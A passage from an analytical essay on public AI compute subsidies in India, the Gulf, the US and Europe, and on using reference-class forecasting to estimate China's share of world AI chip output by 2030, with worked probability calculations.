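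The government will buy five years of computing time in advance on the next 10,000 GPUs and hand it out to applicants. Buying every hour at the average price so far, about 115 rupees, would cost roughly 5,000 crore rupees, nearly half the mission's budget. Taxpayers, rather than the companies, would pay for any GPUs that nobody used.

India also supports models directly. It has selected 20 proposals and pays the full computing cost of foundation models, which are general models that others build on. It pays 40 per cent for other AI work, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. The best-known recipient, Sarvam, has built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In return for the computing time, the government is due to receive 1 to 2 per cent of the company, according to Free Press Journal's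 *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion.

None of these models is at the frontier. In November, Sarvam announced that it would also run other companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several from China. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan) blames a policy that selects a few companies without building an industry around them. Selling access to foreign models may still be good business for Sarvam, and it could put the idle GPUs to use.

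### The Gulf and the United States

The Gulf states have plenty of money and energy but need American permission to buy the best chips. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 agreed to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. An Abu Dhabi government institute has also produced its own models. One of them, Falcon 180B, led a popular ranking of open models in 2023, but none of the leading models of late 2026 comes from the Gulf.

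The US government helps mostly with land, power and its own computer purchases. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres and new power plants. In October it announced Solstice, a computer with 100,000 Nvidia chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. But the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which paid for them almost entirely with private money.

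### Does subsidy add computing power or move it?

Most public programmes are small next to private spending. Nvidia should make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, which would be worth $236 billion at $40,000 each, about the price Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300. The EU's €10 billion, which it would spend over several years, is about 5 per cent of that, and India's budget is about half a per cent. Google alone has reportedly committed over $100 billion to AI, according to Qian and colleagues. China's draft $295 billion plan is similar in scale to private spending, but China's main problem is getting the chips.

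Subsidies for data centres probably change where chips go more than how many exist. Factories can make only so many AI chips while advanced memory is scarce, so when Europe buys 100,000 more, other buyers mostly get fewer or pay more. Over several years, higher prices encourage chipmakers to expand, and guaranteed orders may help them borrow to do so.

A government may care mainly about where the chips are. A European hospital may want to keep patient data on computers under European law, and a university may need chips it could never afford at market prices. In a compute race, a country improves its relative position by moving chips from a rival's country to its own, even if the world total stays the same. But a European gigafactory that a large American company rents for its own services does little for Europe's position, except perhaps in a crisis.

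### Why China's models are so close

Computing power alone does not determine how good a country's models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from test scores that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, although Amazon can buy far more advanced chips than any Chinese company.

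The comparison is limited because companies can train for the tests, leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, and Amazon designed Ergo to be cheap to run. But even if the true gap were twice as long, it would still be much shorter than the gap in chip production.

Better methods across the field explain part of this. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third each year, a company three months behind would need about 76 per cent as much as the leader used (3^(−0.25) ≈ 0.76), a saving of only about a quarter. Chinese companies must therefore also have found savings of their own, used their chips more selectively or had other help.

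Chinese AI companies have had access to foreign chips. China bought roughly 4 million AI chips in 2025, mostly Nvidia's, and a training run on 100,000 chips would use only 2.5 per cent of them, so a national shortage need not stop one company from training a very good model. Chinese companies can also still use Nvidia chips abroad, so the scores of Kimi, a Chinese model, are weak evidence that Chinese chips are good enough for frontier training.

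Chinese companies can also learn from their rivals' models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate another model's answers. This saves much of the work of discovering what good answers look like. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls. Its accusation also does not show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, because the model being imitated has to exist first.

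Subsidies are not central to any of these explanations. State money has helped China train engineers and build power stations, but the Chinese companies with the best models are private and relied partly on foreign chips and research. A shortage of computing power may hurt them more after training than during it, because serving a popular model to hundreds of millions of people and running the thousands of experiments behind the next one both take many chips.

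## How should a forecaster use this record?

How much computing power China has in 2030 will depend partly on whether its AI chip industry develops more like its solar panel industry or its airliner industry. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster first asks how similar projects turned out and only then considers what is special about the new one.

### Choosing the precedents

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) explains the method with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman's team was writing a school curriculum in Israel and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar groups had fared, the team's expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own optimistic guess. The team took eight years, and schools rarely used the result.

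Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, propose a way to correct such guesses. The forecaster finds the average result for similar cases, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, and then moves the estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, from 0 for useless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

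One of their examples resembles the problem of Chinese AI chips. To predict England's share of the world market for a future transport technology, they suggest estimating England's share across many advanced technologies, then asking how transport would compare with the others.

Flyvbjerg applied the method to large transport projects. On average, railways cost 45 per cent more than forecast and attracted about half the expected passengers. If bad data were the main problem, the errors would average out near zero, so he blames optimism and deliberate exaggeration by people who want approval for their projects. Officials and companies that seek subsidies have a similar incentive to exaggerate.

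He could draw on several hundred forecasts, though, and he concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology. There are only a few Chinese subsidy drives to compare, and those for solar panels and airliners support opposite predictions. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls arguments over which precedent applies "reference class tennis", according to LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view*. Each side can insist that its precedent is the obvious one, and the method provides no way to decide between them.

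*Reference class forecasting* (Conversable Economist, 2023) reports Kahneman's advice to use several reference classes and think harder if they disagree. The forecaster should also define each class by something observable in advance, such as whether foreign companies will sell the technology. A class defined by its outcome, such as "industries that China came to dominate", would always predict success because it contains only successes.

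### How earlier forecasts did

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues predicted in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that memory would limit Huawei's output more than SMIC's factories would. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, and SMIC could make millions more with at most 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of its advanced capacity. But China had obtained only 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei would soon use them up. The Chinese memory maker CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. With enough memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips.

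They were right about the shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000) for an Ascend 950DT card, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier. Their figure of 805,000 Ascends for 2025 also matches later estimates.

Patel and colleagues were wrong about the total for 2026. They expected Huawei to make fewer Ascends than in 2025, and fewer than a million unless it got more foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million. Half of these use slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for the leading models, and another 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Without the slower-memory chips, Huawei's output would be 750,000, slightly less than in 2025. Patel and colleagues were therefore right about the shortage but underestimated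 how well Huawei would work around it.

Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese HBM will supply 240,000 chips in 2026 is also close to the forecast. But it relies on SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's capacity, so the agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared Huawei's total computing power with Nvidia's. In a deliberately generous case, McGuire assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. His central case assumed half as many chips and put the figure below 3 per cent, falling to 1 per cent by 2027.

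The generous case has been more accurate so far. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, four times the US Commerce Department's June estimate for all of China, though the department may not have counted chips with TSMC dies. For 2026, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, close to the generous case's 4 per cent. The match is partly luck, because the generous case overestimated both companies' output and the errors partly cancelled out in the ratio.

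McGuire was less accurate about politics. He called China's refusal to import some Nvidia chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", but a year later Beijing was still telling its companies not to use them in China.

Other forecasts made at about the same time had mixed results. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, correctly expected Chinese chips to stay at least a generation behind, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang said China was "very, very close". They also noted that, on past trends, Chinese chips could match foreign ones in memory bandwidth within a generation, but the Ascend 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. Li, in *Domestic AI chips forecast to capture over half of China's market*, reported a 2025 prediction that Chinese companies would have more than half of the market by 2027. They reached that share at least a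 year early, helped by the collapse of Nvidia's sales.

The table compares these forecasts with some official plans and targets.

| Source | Prediction or target | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's 2007 energy plan | 1.8 gigawatts of solar by 2020 | About 255 gigawatts |
| *Made in China 2025* | 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2025 | 18% to 41%, depending on the measure and year |
| Beijing's airliner target | 10% of the home market by 2025 | 16 C919s built by early 2025 |
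| US Commerce Department | 200,000 Chinese AI chips in 2025 | About 800,000 from Huawei alone |
| Patel and colleagues | Under 1 million Ascends in 2026 | 1.5 million |
| McGuire, generous case | 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | 3.8% |
| Li | Over half of China's AI chip market by 2027 | 79% to 90% in 2026 |

Official target dates for difficult products have tended to be too early, and the EU's 20 per cent chip target has the same problem. Forecasts of how much China would eventually make have more often been too low. Early critics of China's electric cars expected too little, as did the American officials who were surprised by SMIC's 7-nanometre phone chip.

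This pattern is only suggestive, because the forecasts are not a random sample. Kahneman and Tversky warn that people tend to remember surprises, and a forecast that China would fail is more memorable if China then succeeds. Still, a forecaster has some reason to expect delays past official dates and to allow for more output than seems likely. More output may not mean a larger share of the world total, since rivals may also grow faster than expected.

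### What AI scenarios assume

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, takes its computing figures from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow tenfold to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and China's share to stay at around 12 per cent. He based this on the supply of wafers, packaging and memory, and on weak enforcement of export controls.

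He seems to have underestimated the leader's growth. He forecast that all companies together would make chips equivalent to 25 million H100s in 2026, but Epoch AI now expects 23 million from Nvidia alone. If Nvidia still had the 60 per cent market share he estimated for 2024, the world total would be about 38 million.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends the scenario's view of China. It forecasts that China will make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces strict controls on equipment and components. It covers export controls, spending, energy and talent but does not mention solar panels, electric cars or any other subsidy drive.

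That omission matters little for 2027, because new factories take years to build, but it matters more for the 2030s. The difference between the group's early and late dates depends on how fast a subsidised industry can learn without foreign tools, and earlier subsidy drives offer some evidence about that.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe, projects that China's share of world compute will rise from 11 per cent to about 15 per cent by 2031. It takes the later figure from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, so a forecaster should not count the two scenarios as independent forecasts. *Compute Forecast* also measures compute by electricity use. In H100-equivalents, China's current share is only about 5 per cent, because its chips need more power for the same work. Both scenarios count the foreign chips that China owns, so their figures are weak evidence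 of how many chips it can make.

Online forecasters are more optimistic about Chinese manufacturing. In Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab achieve volume production* (2023), they gave China a 99 per cent chance of reaching volume production of 5-nanometre chips before 2030, 90 per cent for 3-nanometre chips and 49 per cent for 2-nanometre chips. They also gave a 76 per cent chance that a Chinese factory would pass 150 million transistors per square millimetre by 2027, although SMIC's next process should have only about 137 million. Part of the disagreement may be about names, because a company can call a process "3-nanometre" without matching TSMC's density.

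The site's odds can also change a lot before much is known. Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* gave a 54 per cent chance that a Chinese company would train a frontier model mainly on Chinese chips before 2027. By September 2025, Metaculus was running a question on whether those odds would pass 85 per cent, *Will the community prediction be higher than 85.00% on 2025-09-12* (2025). The best-documented attempt at this, DeepSeek's, failed. Metaculus publishes the combined odds without a shared explanation for them, so we cannot tell how much its forecasters relied on earlier subsidy drives.

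### A worked estimate

A forecaster could use this record to estimate the chance that Chinese-made chips will supply at least a quarter of the world's new AI compute in 2030, measured in H100-equivalents. All probabilities and adjustments in this estimate are illustrative.

It helps to begin with how fast China would have to gain on its rivals. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 are about 80 per cent of Chinese output, so the Chinese total is about 1.1 million. That is 0.048 times Nvidia's 23 million. To supply a quarter of the world total, China would have to produce a third as much as everyone else:

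relative growth per year = (final ratio ÷ starting ratio)^(1/years) = (0.333 ÷ 0.048)^(1/4) ≈ 1.6

If foreign output doubled each year, Chinese output would have to grow about 3.2-fold. This estimate favors China because it excludes Google and other foreign suppliers and counts Huawei chips whose dies came from TSMC. The table uses the same formula for earlier cases.

| Case | Change in market share | Relative growth per year |
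|---|---|---|
| Chinese ships, 2000–23 | About 10% to 50% | 1.1 |
| Chinese chips in China's own market, 2013–22 | 13% to 41% | 1.2 |
| Chinese solar cells, 2006–13 | 14% to 60% | 1.4 |
| CXMT's ordinary memory, 2025–26 | 5% to 9% | 1.9 |
| Chinese AI chips, 2026–30 (required) | 5% to 25% | 1.6 |

China's AI chips would therefore have to gain market share faster than its solar cells did during their great expansion. At solar's pace, they would supply about 15 per cent of new compute in 2030 and pass a quarter in about 2032. CXMT gained share faster, but only for one year and during a boom.

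The forecaster next chooses a starting chance from each class. Suppose solar and batteries suggest a 20 per cent chance of success by 2030, since even solar's pace would fall short. Suppose airliners and advanced processors suggest 2 per cent. These chances are easier to adjust as odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20 per cent chance gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.

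| | Starting from solar and batteries | Starting from airliners and processors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chance | 20% | 2% |
| Starting odds | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Export controls | × 1/4 | Already counted |
| Demand for second-best products | Already counted | × 2 |
| Fast-moving frontier | × 1/2 | Already counted |
| Final odds | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Final chance | 3% | 4% |

A forecaster who starts from solar has to lower the odds of success to account for export controls, because solar companies had foreign machines. Strong demand is no reason to raise those odds, since solar companies also had plenty of customers. Someone who starts from airliners and processors has to raise the odds for strong demand, because airliners had hardly any willing customers, but has no reason to lower them for export controls, because both industries already lacked important foreign technology.

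The starting chances differ by a factor of ten, but the results are similar because both routes end up using nearly the same facts. The exact match comes from the chosen numbers. Other choices would move the answer a long way:

- If the forecaster starts from a 70 per cent chance because China dominated solar eventually, and forgets that the deadline is 2030, the result is 23 per cent.
- If export controls on memory and tools end soon enough that they need no adjustment, the solar route gives 11 per cent.
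- If the forecaster starts from airliners and processors and then also lowers the odds for export controls and the fast frontier, the result is 0.5 per cent.

The last answer counts the same evidence twice. SMIC's trouble with advanced processors is largely a result of export controls and TSMC's rapid progress, so an estimate based on that trouble already accounts for both. Low yields, scarce memory and high prices for Ascend chips are also closely related, and a forecaster who lowers the odds separately for each will be far too confident.

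In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. If that were still 80 per cent of Chinese output, China would make 15 to 22 million. Even if Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level of about 100 million, China's share of the combined total would be only 13 to 18 per cent. This supports a low estimate of China's share but is not a reason to lower it further, because the scenario and the estimate rest on the same memory shortage and export controls.

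A reasonable answer is therefore about 3 or 4 per cent, though 1 or 10 per cent would also be defensible. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people gave ranges they were 98 per cent sure of, the true value typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time. The deadline matters more than most inputs. If Chinese AI chips gained ground at solar's pace until 2035, they would supply about 45 per cent of new compute.

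### What should change the estimate

The most direct indicator is China's growth relative to Nvidia and other foreign suppliers. To supply a quarter of new compute in 2030 at a steady pace of growth, China would need to supply about 7 per cent in 2027 and 11 per cent in 2028. If its share is still near 5 per cent at the end of 2027, reaching a quarter by 2030 would require even faster growth.

Sales are a less reliable guide than output. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by about 60 per cent to $12 billion in 2026. As with memory, part of that rise may come from higher prices.

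HBM output should give earlier warning. Epoch AI uses an estimate that CXMT will devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027, almost twice as many as a year earlier. It takes about five months to turn a wafer into a finished AI chip, so memory that CXMT starts after July 2030 would come too late for chips finished by the end of that year. Output also depends on yield, which was still only 20 to 30 per cent in October 2026.

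Suppose CXMT raises its yield to 60 per cent by the end of 2027, and a forecaster thinks this is three times as likely if China will reach a quarter as if it won't. The forecaster should then triple the odds that China will reach a quarter, which would raise a 3.5 per cent chance to about 10 per cent. The forecaster should not triple the odds again when HBM output rises, because the better yield would be one of the reasons for the rise.

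A forecaster should count a Chinese EUV machine once a factory uses it to make chips for sale. A prototype or a brighter light source is much weaker evidence. Metaculus forecasters gave an 87 per cent chance that a Chinese factory would use EUV in volume production before 2033, but a machine that started work in 2029 would hardly affect output in 2030. It would matter much more to a forecast for 2035.

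It also matters whether weak companies fail. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers expand. If local governments keep the weakest designers in business, scarce memory will go into inferior products. That risk should change the estimate only slightly, because China's earlier drives do not show that success depends on letting companies fail quickly.

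Changes to American export controls could move the estimate either way. McGuire calculates that 3 million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Those chips would help Chinese AI companies but would not count as Chinese-made, and they might eventually take customers from Huawei, which would lower the estimate. If the United States and its allies instead sold China more HBM or better chipmaking machines, Huawei could make more chips, and the estimate should rise.
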